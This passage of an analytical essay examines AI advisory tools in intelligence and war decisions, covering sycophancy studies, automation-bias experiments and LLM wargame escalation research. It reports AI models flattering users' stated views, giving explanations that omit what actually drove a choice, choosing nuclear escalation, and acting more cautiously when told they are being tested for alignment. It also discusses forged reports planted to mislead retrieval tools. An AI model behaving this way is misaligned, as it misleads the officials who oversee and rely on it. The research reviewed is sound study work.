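| "Are they about to attack?" | States no belief but mentions only one possibility |
| "Where is the brigade, and what would we expect to see before an attack, an exercise or a bluff?" | Gives the tool nothing to agree with and asks for evidence that could separate the three |

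The third wording is long, and a frightened minister is unlikely to come up with it. An aide or a separate program could restate the question before it reaches the tool. The original question should stay on file with the answer, because someone who reads only the answer cannot tell that the question was leading.

AI tools can flatter users about their plans as well as their beliefs. Naveed and Fain report that when users told the uninstructed model they really liked a piece of work, its feedback was more favourable than its neutral feedback in 95 percent of the comparisons with a clear difference. The figure for the accuracy-first version was 65 percent. A minister who wants an honest opinion of a plan should therefore not tell the tool whose plan it is or whether they like it.

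### Getting a tool to disagree

The simplest remedy is to have the tool answer before the user gives an opinion. The results support this, since even the most sycophantic version was as accurate as the others on neutral questions. The service could record that first answer and show any later change beside it, with the reason. A minister could then see whether the answer changed because of a new satellite picture or only because he or she objected.

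A leader's view is hard to hide completely from an AI tool. A tool that remembers earlier conversations may already have a record of it, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* studies such personal context as one possible influence on sycophancy. The documents can also reveal the leader's view if analysts wrote them with it in mind.

Officials can also ask for the strongest case against their view, which will turn up reports that a one-sided question missed. But a language model can write a good case for almost anything. Naveed and Fain gave the uninstructed model 1,591 pairs of stories describing the same personal conflict from opposite sides. In 25 percent of the pairs, it told each party that they were not in the wrong. The agreement-first version did so in 63 percent.

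To check whether a question's wording is influencing the tool's answer, an aide could ask in separate conversations why a neighbouring country will attack and why it will not, and request a probability each time. If the tool answers 80 percent for an attack and 75 percent against one, both cannot be right, and the wording has probably influenced at least one of them.

A service could go further and build an AI devil's advocate to generate arguments against every draft assessment. Kent had doubts about a similar practice, always warning of the worst case. He feared readers would tire of the "cry of wolf" and ignore a real warning, or be frightened into a terrible decision. Such a tool has the same problem, because its objections to a sound assessment look much like its objections to a bad one. The low trust ratings for the accuracy-first model also suggest that officials might switch it off.

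McCone's dissent was sincere and correct, but it achieved little even though he was the head of the CIA. According to Lehman, his pressure led officials to re-examine other ways of photographing Cuba, but the estimate kept its conclusion. An automatic objection from a program with no belief in the matter would probably carry less weight. The objection would be more useful if it proposed something to check, such as a flight over San Cristóbal.

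An automatic dissenter can also help a deceiver. Suppose the neighbour really is about to attack and has planted reports of an exercise. A tool instructed to argue against an attack will find those reports and present them as persuasively as it can. In September 1962 it would have found plenty of material, because Soviet diplomats and propagandists were hinting at a confrontation over Berlin. Lehman thought these hints were a smokescreen. The dissenter should therefore show the grade and origin of every item it uses, and say how much of its case would remain if the weakest source were lying.

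Finally, a service could give each explanation to a separate tool. All three would use the same graded reports, but one would argue that they point to an attack, another to an exercise and a third to a bluff. An analyst would then compare the results. The service would not need to tell any of the tools which explanation the minister prefers. But the comparison will not expose a forged report that all three treat as genuine.

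Giving three explanations the same amount of space can also make them look equally likely when their probabilities are very different. If exercises are ten times as common as attacks, the analyst should say so before anyone reads the arguments. Separate tools are probably better for finding evidence that one search missed than for deciding which explanation is right.

### Political pressure and the CIA's retractions

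A leader's preferences can also influence analysis without a leading question if analysts think unwelcome conclusions will damage their careers. In a recent American dispute, each side accuses the other of politicizing intelligence.

On 20 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 intelligence products from the past decade to be retracted or substantially revised. He said they fell short of the agency's standards of impartiality. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds of reports, and an internal review under the deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed. The CIA retracted 17 and recalled two for revision, according to IANS's *CIA retracts 19 intel reports over bias concerns*, which cites the Washington Post.

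The CIA released redacted versions of three retracted intelligence reports, which covered women in violent white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. Lyngaas (2026) noted in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that the three came from the Biden, Obama and first Trump administrations, so the board did not select only reports from Democratic presidencies.

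Supporters thought the reports had moved from analysis into advocacy. C-Fam, a socially conservative advocacy group, argued that the reports recommended promoting LGBT rights and spending more on reproductive health. It also objected that the contraception report relied mainly on groups that stood to receive the money. If that is accurate, the criticism is legitimate under ODNI's standard on source quality.

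Critics objected to the reasons for the retractions and to who had chosen the reports. President Trump had named new members to the board in February 2025, including the former Republican congressman Devin Nunes and Katie Miller, the wife of his adviser Stephen Miller, according to The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that professionals should judge analytic standards and political appointees should not appear to dictate acceptable conclusions.

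Brian O'Neill, a former CIA official who reviewed the President's Daily Brief, read the three reports and found that they cited evidence and drew implications without recommending policy. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, he accepted that services should enforce their standards but thought they should do so internally. He expects the public retractions to make analysts hedge and avoid subjects that could get them into trouble.

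O'Neill and C-Fam disagree about what the same three reports contain, and readers can check the redacted texts themselves. Nobody outside government can check the other 16, so the public evidence is not enough to tell whether the whole list reflects poor analysis, political preference or both. It is also too early to know whether analysts have become more cautious.

The retractions could affect AI tools as well as analysts. A retrieval tool cannot find a report that the service has removed from its store. This helps when the report is fabricated, and it would have helped with Curveball's. But if a government removes sound reports because it dislikes their conclusions, a minister who asks for the strongest contrary case may get a weak one, with no sign that a better one existed. A service could reduce this risk by keeping a visible entry for each retracted report that states why it was removed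 and who ordered the removal.

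## How far officials follow AI advice

When an AI tool agrees with an official, nobody can tell how much the official relies on it, so cases where they disagree are more informative. For example, a tool might put the chance of an attack by the neighbour's missile brigade at 80 percent when a minister who has read the same reports would have said 20. The minister could be just as wrong to ignore the tool as to follow it.

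### Trusting a tool too much or too little

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as when the minister orders an alert because the tool mistook a forged report for a real one. An error of omission is failing to act because the tool raised no alarm. The tool might miss the neighbour's preparations, for example, if the neighbour had planted enough reports of a routine exercise to hide them.

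Automation bias is relying too much on an automated system. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), people with this bias typically pay less attention to the tool and to the task, and in severe cases they follow the tool even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice from an automated system.

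How much an official should trust a tool depends on its accuracy, which contamination can change suddenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a minister working alone is right in 75. A minister who always follows the tool makes 10 mistakes instead of 25. If an adversary then plants enough material to make the tool right only half the time, the same minister makes 50 mistakes. The minister is relying on the tool as before, and its screen looks the same. Such a large drop in accuracy is plausible, given how badly a single false article misled GPT-5 in the *Synthetic Web* experiment.

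### The Patriot batteries and the USS Vincennes

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles and classify them as friendly, unknown or hostile. Both can fire automatically or leave the decision to a person. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two services because they used similar technology in very different ways.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. Critics of the training said it emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews a reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to confirm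 the engagement, and someone did. That confirmation added little protection because the crews had learned to react quickly and not to question the system.

The Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis runs automatically. In 1988 the USS Vincennes nevertheless shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had suggested an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

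It is unclear whether the crew showed algorithm aversion. In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected the system's output and substituted their own judgement. In the earlier comparison, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write more cautiously that the crew apparently failed to recognise what the system was showing them. If the crew saw the correct reading and disbelieved it, more trust in Aegis might have saved the aircraft. If they never took it in, a clearer display might have helped, but more trust would not have. Either way, the crew expected an attack, which probably made them more likely to see one.

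People defer to machines even when they have years to think, so lack of time may not fully explain both disasters. The British Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita include the case although the software was not AI. Despite substantial evidence of errors in the system, the people relying on it found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. Like the Post Office's managers, ministers see a system's output but rarely the events behind it.

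### Identifying aircraft at West Point

Accidents cannot show how often people follow bad advice, because nobody investigates the cases in which they ignored it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured this in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that they were told came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

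People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly more inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This pattern is a reason for caution about the basic AI briefings that Hughes and colleagues recommend for British decision-makers, since a short briefing could lead a wary minister to rely on AI too much. But the experiment compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned. It also included very few people who knew much about AI, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the knowledge questions correctly.

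In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets (%) | Comparable public (%) |
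|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all trials | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right, share of all trials | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3 | 18.2 |

The first row understates how often wrong advice misled people, because it includes trials in which the advice was right. The last row counts only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. Since the AI was wrong about half the time, both rates are roughly double those in the first row. Cadets were still less than half as likely as the civilians to make an error by following the AI.

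The middle row is less useful than it looks as a measure of what Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, because it seems to include cadets who chose the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and sensibly kept it. Kahn and colleagues describe counting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easy rounds with any AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44 percent with an AI, or about 519), and contradictions should have made up only about half of those.

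The advice would have been right in about 258 of the 516 trials, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. If their first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in the practice rounds, they already agreed with the advice in about 200 of the 229. In the other 30 or so, they rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake, out of about 60 such chances. So the cadets probably did reject good advice quite often, but in perhaps 6 percent of all trials rather than the 44 percent that includes cases of agreement.

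People mostly kept their first answer, whoever the adviser was. Cadets changed 14 percent of their answers after advice, and civilians changed 23 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to the cadets, but they switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing.

Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good judgement, and it usually would be if the labels were accurate. In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random, so the cadets could not use the label to judge whether it was correct. A forged report has the same effect, because the description "thoroughly tested" remains true of a tool even when a forgery makes its answer wrong.

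It is also unclear whether training made the cadets more resistant to bad advice. Kahn and colleagues think it probably helped but say they cannot prove it. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, and 72 percent of them were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians. They were also much better at the task. In practice rounds the civilians identified only 52 percent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In the adjusted analysis, though, neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI clearly predicted who would follow bad advice.

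### A simulated nuclear crisis

Tao, whose advice on running decision aids in parallel came from an undergraduate thesis, tested 113 people on a task much closer to deciding on war than identifying an aircraft is. Each participant went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

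One group had only the indicators. The other two also received a risk assessment that they believed came from a specialised language model, though Tao had written it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI was reliable in all four for one of the groups that received its assessments, but for the other it failed once, giving an absurdly high risk for a calm situation. In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

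| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis (%) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8 |
| AI that had always been reliable | 31.4 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1 |

With 113 participants, these percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44, so 3, 11 and 4 people launched. The effect is large but depends on about eight people. The people with the reliable AI also raised their own estimates of the danger, although they had the same indicators as everyone else. The AI had changed their view of the situation, so they were not just obeying its recommendation.

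The experiment had no group that received the same false warning from a human adviser. Tao acknowledges that participants might have followed a credible person just as readily, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong name for the effect. The West Point result makes this more plausible, because the cadets responded to AI and human advice about equally. A course on the weaknesses of AI would do little to help officials who defer to any confident adviser.

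It is unclear whether real leaders would do better. Most participants (68 percent) reported no relevant expertise, and people who command real weapons might think much harder before using them. Tao also gives reasons to expect them to do worse. A real crisis brings more stress and far more than 25 indicators, and a leader may have had months of good experience with a tool instead of four rounds.

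Tao gave the same survey to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are now very old, and ten runs per condition is a small sample.

In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 described the indicators as high-risk and did not give the AI's warning as a reason, although it had never launched on those indicators alone. A minister who read such an explanation would think the model had weighed the evidence, when it had apparently adopted another tool's conclusion.

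### What senior officials and officers have said

In January 2024, Hughes and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise on election security with 16 senior officials from across the British government. The officials discussed what to do about invented outputs from an AI system that sorted material into categories.

The officials were much more suspicious of the AI than they usually are of other intelligence. They thought its findings could justify an investigation but not a high-stakes decision, and they wanted confirmation from open and secret sources that they could understand. One official said they knew too little about AI to feel "confident enough to make a decision". Those who knew more about the technology led the conversation, which partly excluded the others. In a real meeting, the most technically confident person might therefore decide how far everyone else trusts the tool.

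Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that these officials may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching how they treated AI. The exercise also excluded tampering with AI systems. Asking for confirmation is sensible, but a deceiver can plant the confirmation too. Officials may also have become less cautious since 2024. Hughes and colleagues expected them to ask for less assurance as they got used to AI in daily life, and less than two years later a president reportedly spent hours questioning a chatbot.

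In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed American officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future generals and admirals study. In October 2023, the officers read descriptions of an AI technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted each version. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilian deaths.

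On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Trust fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

These are the preferences one would hope for, but they are weak evidence of how officers would behave with an AI adviser. The survey gave them no advice to follow or reject. They also learned the results, such as the number of civilian deaths, before being asked whether they trusted the system, whereas a commander in a crisis must decide without knowing the outcome. Despite the article's title, the scenario described a new technology used by Army forces in a war, and Lushenko assumes the officers' attitudes carry over to strategic decisions.

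### The Israeli targeting experiments

The largest of these military studies contradicts the usual fear of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers rebuilt the interface of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the three researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die, but that more detailed information removed the difference.

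Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias in targeting so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. The criticism is fair, and the experiments are a good reason to stop assuming that every officer will approve a machine's choice without scrutiny. Shereshevsky also stresses that the experiments come from a single study with clear limitations.

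People who prefer human information may still fail to notice bad advice. Suppose participants approved 70 percent of mistaken strikes proposed by human officers and 60 percent of those proposed by an AI (invented numbers). They would show algorithm aversion by this measure but would still approve most of the AI's mistakes. The safety of a decision depends on whether people can tell good advice from bad, which this comparison does not measure.

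People may also behave differently in a war than in an experiment. A reader of Schneier on Security quoted a passage about reports that many Israeli operators in Gaza had approved the Lavender system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, headquarters made the important decision about how far to trust the system, and an experiment on individual operators would miss it.

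Some users may ignore a tool without deciding to reject it. A project published by the Australian Army Research Centre monitored participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. Its findings suggest that people working with an AI decision aid may not consider its data at all. This resembles the more cautious account of the Vincennes. If an experiment recorded only the final choice, researchers could easily mistake this behavior for algorithm aversion.

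### Who has been tested, and on what

| Study | Participants | Task | Test of false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | Identify aircraft, then keep or change the answer | Wrong advice, with the aircraft visible |
| Tao | 113 people, mostly without expertise | Decide on a nuclear strike | Wrong advice, with sound indicators visible |
| Hughes and colleagues | 16 senior British officials | Discuss invented AI outputs | None; tampering excluded |
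| Lushenko | Officers at two American war colleges | Rate trust in described systems | None; no advice given |
| Shereshevsky | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or reject strikes | Compared AI with human information |

None of the groups studied here was both senior and working from a contaminated feed. The senior officials and officers received no false information. The cadets, students and volunteers who received false advice from the AI could check it against their other evidence, which was sound.

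A contaminated feed would remove that check. If the neighbour plants an agent's report, an intercept and a picture of dummy launchers, the tool and the minister will both see signs of an attack, and the tool's warning will match the evidence the minister checks it against. Someone who resisted the AI in Tao's experiment by trusting the indicators could be fooled by them here.

These experiments show that some people will follow an AI against good evidence and that others will ignore it when it is right. They give little idea of how often officials would notice that the evidence itself was false.

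### Training on failures

Tao's result suggests the simple remedy of letting officials see a tool fail before they have to depend on it. People who had seen one failure launched about as often as people with no AI. But the failure in training was nearly identical to the one in the final crisis and came only a few minutes earlier. Officials trained months before a crisis might have forgotten the lesson, and might not recognise a different kind of failure.

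The experiment also did not test whether one failure made people too suspicious. Every participant's final crisis contained a false alarm, so someone who had stopped listening to the AI would have done very well. To test this, Tao would have needed a second version of the final crisis, in which the AI correctly warned of a threat that was hard to see in the indicators. Ministers trained only on false alarms may learn to ignore real warnings.

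Users need such training more when their tools are reliable. The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A tool that fails once a year gives its users almost no practice in catching failures, so the service has to provide that practice.

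A useful drill would mix true warnings, false alarms and false reassurance, so that officials could not do well by always accepting or always rejecting the tool's advice. In some rounds the tool would misread sound reports, and in others it would accurately summarise forged ones. Officials could catch the misreadings by opening the reports, but would need to ask about the sources to catch the forgeries. The instructor should count both kinds of mistake and include cases where the tool gives no advice, since the West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission.

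Lectures about a tool's limits are probably not enough. Shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, the company's president, Jon McNeill, tested the system. He wrote afterwards that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, and that he knew this was "not a recommended use". Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users, which could require people to show that they can supervise a tool, not just that they have read about it.

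### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is for officials to write down their own estimate before they see the tool's. This keeps the official's view independent, and withholding the estimate from the tool until it has answered guards against sycophancy. If a minister writes 20 percent and the tool gives 80, the minister has a reason to find out which report caused the gap. A minister who sees the tool's estimate first may never realize that they would have disagreed with it.

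It is plausible that people resist bad advice better if they answer before seeing it, but the evidence is limited. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered first, so there was no group to compare them with. They did resist bad advice better than the people with a reliable AI in Tao's experiment, who saw the warning and the indicators together, but the tasks and participants were too different for this comparison to show much.

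Deciding first may also make people stubborn. By the rough estimate above, cadets rejected about half of the correct advice that would have fixed a mistake. A minister who has announced a view to the cabinet has even more reason to defend it, so it is probably better to record the first estimate in a private note than by a show of hands. After seeing the advice, the official should have to give a reason for changing or keeping the estimate.

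Writing an estimate before reading the tool's draft would also keep people in practice. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 switched off, and the aircraft crashed after the crew stalled it. Some aviation analysts worried afterwards that pilots had become too dependent on automation to fly well without it. Intelligence analysts who always begin with the tool's draft could similarly lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. But writing an estimate first takes time, and it does not help with forged reports that both the minister and the tool have read.

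### Explaining the advice

In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. That is useful if the recommendations are sound, but if they are based on forged reports, the extra detail may just make a bad strike easier to approve. An explanation such as "The brigade has taken on fuel, left barracks and received orders to fire" could accurately state why a tool predicts an attack even if the neighbour invented all three reports.

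Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs prompt people to question an AI's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This fits the medical experiment in which people who saw a confidence score for each step of an argument checked less themselves.

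The most useful explanation for a minister is probably a short list of the reports that most affect the answer, with each report's origin and grade and how the answer would change without it. A minister who reads that the estimate falls from 80 to 30 percent without the clerk's report can ask about that report. A fluent paragraph of reasoning gives the minister nothing similar to ask about, and the GPT-3.5 runs show that it can leave out the real cause. Software should calculate each change by rerunning the assessment without the report, because a model's own account of what influenced it may be wrong.

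Officials also need to know when the tool has changed. Boeing added flight-control software to its 737 Max without properly explaining it to pilots. In three incidents, two of them fatal crashes, pilots did not respond as the company had assumed. Suppliers can update a language model with as little explanation. An official who has spent six months learning when to doubt a tool may have to relearn this after an update, and should be told about the update before the next crisis.

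## Whether the tool should recommend action

A government can limit an AI tool's influence by limiting what officials ask it for. A minister who asks about a neighbouring country's missile brigade could get three kinds of answer.

| Output | Example | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| What is reported | "A clerk heard from a driver that the brigade has orders to fire." | Open the clerk's report |
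| What it probably means | "An attack this week is unlikely (25–35%)." | Compare it with the other evidence, and later with events |
| What to do | "Strike the brigade tonight." | No original to open; the answer also depends on what ministers are willing to risk |

Intelligence analysts usually avoid recommending policy. One complaint about the reports that the CIA retracted in 2026 was that they had recommended policies. Military software increasingly recommends action. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes systems that collect and display battlefield data from those that propose courses of action, such as the Pentagon's Thunderforge planning project.

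### Why a false report does more harm in a combined tool

In the earlier example, three copies of one report raised the estimated probability of an attack to 95 percent, although the evidence supported only 27 percent. Suppose ministers would strike first only if an attack were at least 90 percent likely. A tool that gives only a recommendation would tell them to strike without showing them the figure or that one clerk was behind all three copies. They could not tell that the advice would change if the copies were counted as one report. If the tool gave them the 95 percent assessment instead, someone could ask what it was based on.

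A recommendation also includes a political judgement about which mistake would be worse, a needless strike or a missed attack. If the minister disagrees with a tool that both assesses the reports and recommends action, it is hard to tell whether they doubt the reports or would accept a different risk.

The three outputs will also tend to agree, because the same forged report influenced all of them. The summary supports the assessment and the assessment supports the strike, so the case can look strong. Separating the outputs does not correct the error, but it gives people two chances to find it before anyone proposes an action.

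### Models in the role of leaders

Most research on recommendations has put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), a single model played all eight nations in each 14-turn game, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now very old.

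Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They wrote that the models' responses "can be more aggressive", as quoted by Touchent (2026) in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, puts the finding more strongly, describing the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts.

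In Payne's own simulation, three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases random accidents built into the game escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to full nuclear war.

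GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when a game had a deadline. Its escalation typically peaked at nuclear posturing in open-ended games, but went beyond threatening a strategic strike in games with deadlines. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

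No model chose any of the eight options to make concessions or surrender. This is worrying in a possible adviser, but the models were playing to win, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A tool might answer very differently if a minister asked it for a way out of a crisis.

The written assessments did not always lead to restrained actions. In one turn, Claude noted that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike. A minister who saw a similar warning in a tool's assessment could not assume that the recommendation reflected it.

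*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of MBA students who had read the same briefings. The four simulations covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched about 17 to 33 percent of the time.

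Agreement between the students and the models may have fallen in the second round partly because the wildfire simulation, which produced the most agreement, had only one round. Agreement with students is also a weak test of good advice. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The models' explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation, which could make a severe recommendation sound milder than it was.

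### Small changes that alter the advice

Changing a model's settings or instructions may make its advice less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking it to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

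Their result is good evidence that a model's aggression depends partly on its set-up. But the game did not measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a nation that gave up everything could still score well. And an instruction to de-escalate helps only against false alarms. If the neighbour has planted reassuring reports before a real attack, the instruction pushes the advice in the direction the neighbour wants.

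If a few words can make advice milder, other words can presumably make it harsher. Researchers tested this on newer models in 2026. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues had eight models choose responses to 76 escalation scenarios, with options from no escalation to nuclear use. Touchent had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100.

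| Study | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | The country being advised is North Korea instead of the United States | Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time instead of 10% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Added sentences say that the country's survival is at risk and mention a strategic nuclear strike | Nuclear choices rose by 8 points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM; no clear change for the other five |
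| Touchent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 must reason in Japanese instead of English | It launched in 37% of runs instead of 93% |
| Chupilkin | An added sentence tells the model that it is being tested for alignment with human values | Average willingness to start a war was 7 instead of 21 |

Some differences between countries may be reasonable, because nuclear doctrines differ. When advising China, the models mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first in a quarter of the answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed. But the direction of the differences varies. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that older models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Its questions were also different, so a government could not simply correct for a known national bias.

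The advice also varied when the wording stayed the same. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Most of the nuclear choices were threats, and every model chose actual nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. A minister who asked only once would not know that a second answer might differ. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint, since the most consistent model, Gemini, chose nuclear use most often.

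In Touchent's experiment, Claude launched in 40 percent of runs when the English prompt did not mention a language for its reasoning. Telling it to write all its analysis in English raised that to 93 percent, although an English prompt would normally produce English reasoning anyway. The launch rates are weak evidence about real advice, because the prompt told the models that their leaders expected to win and that a launch would guarantee victory. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

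All 20 models Chupilkin tested became less willing to go to war when told about the test. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models when they were not told, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when they were. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive, but a government that announces a test may see a more cautious adviser than it will get in a crisis.

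Wording can also come from the feed. A combined tool reads a planted report in the forger's own words, so the forger could add a sentence about a threat to the nation's survival to a false claim about the brigade. None of these experiments tested this, but an adversary could easily try it.

### What the simulations leave out

Only one of the studies gave models deliberately conflicting intelligence. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 anonymised military engagements since 1945. They added contradictory reports from apparently credible sources in one part of the study and removed 20 to 80 percent of the tactical information in another. They report "catastrophic performance degradation" when information was removed.

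That result concerns gaps in the intelligence, not false reports, and people would probably do worse with less information too. A tool that receives contradictory reports should at least mention the conflict, so that the user knows some evidence points away from its recommendation. The scenarios were also about battlefield tactics, which is a different problem from a minister's decision about whether to go to war.

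The other simulations did not test planted intelligence. Solopova and colleagues gave the models and the students the same briefings, and Chupilkin's models received forecasts they could not question. A false forecast of an easy victory would have changed the factor that most of those models weighed most heavily. The accidents in Payne's simulation came a little closer to deception, because a player could not tell that its opponent had escalated by mistake, but the escalation itself was real.

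These studies also had no human leader. Some put the model in the leader's place, and others asked it for advice that nobody received. They show what a model chose under particular instructions, but not whether a minister would have followed its advice. Tao's experiment is more relevant to that question, since some people in it launched after a false AI warning. Rivera and colleagues expected advice to a human to be safer than letting a model act alone, but warned that people might come to carry out its proposals with little thought.

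Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises do not settle how much an AI tool may influence those humans. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) is about the more immediate possibility that existing systems will affect decisions on whether and when to go to war.

The multiple-choice tests by Jensen and colleagues also did not give the models the option of asking for more information. A good adviser might have asked in many of the scenarios, and the option matters when a feed may be contaminated. The systems that governments use will have their own instructions and documents, so they may behave differently from the public models tested.

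### Do generated scenarios make attacks seem more likely?

A tool can influence a decision without recommending anything, just by describing what might happen next. Some tools can generate whole crisis scenarios, with maps, timelines and an account of the adversary's thinking. Critics call this "synthetic foresight" and fear it will make unlikely attacks seem probable.

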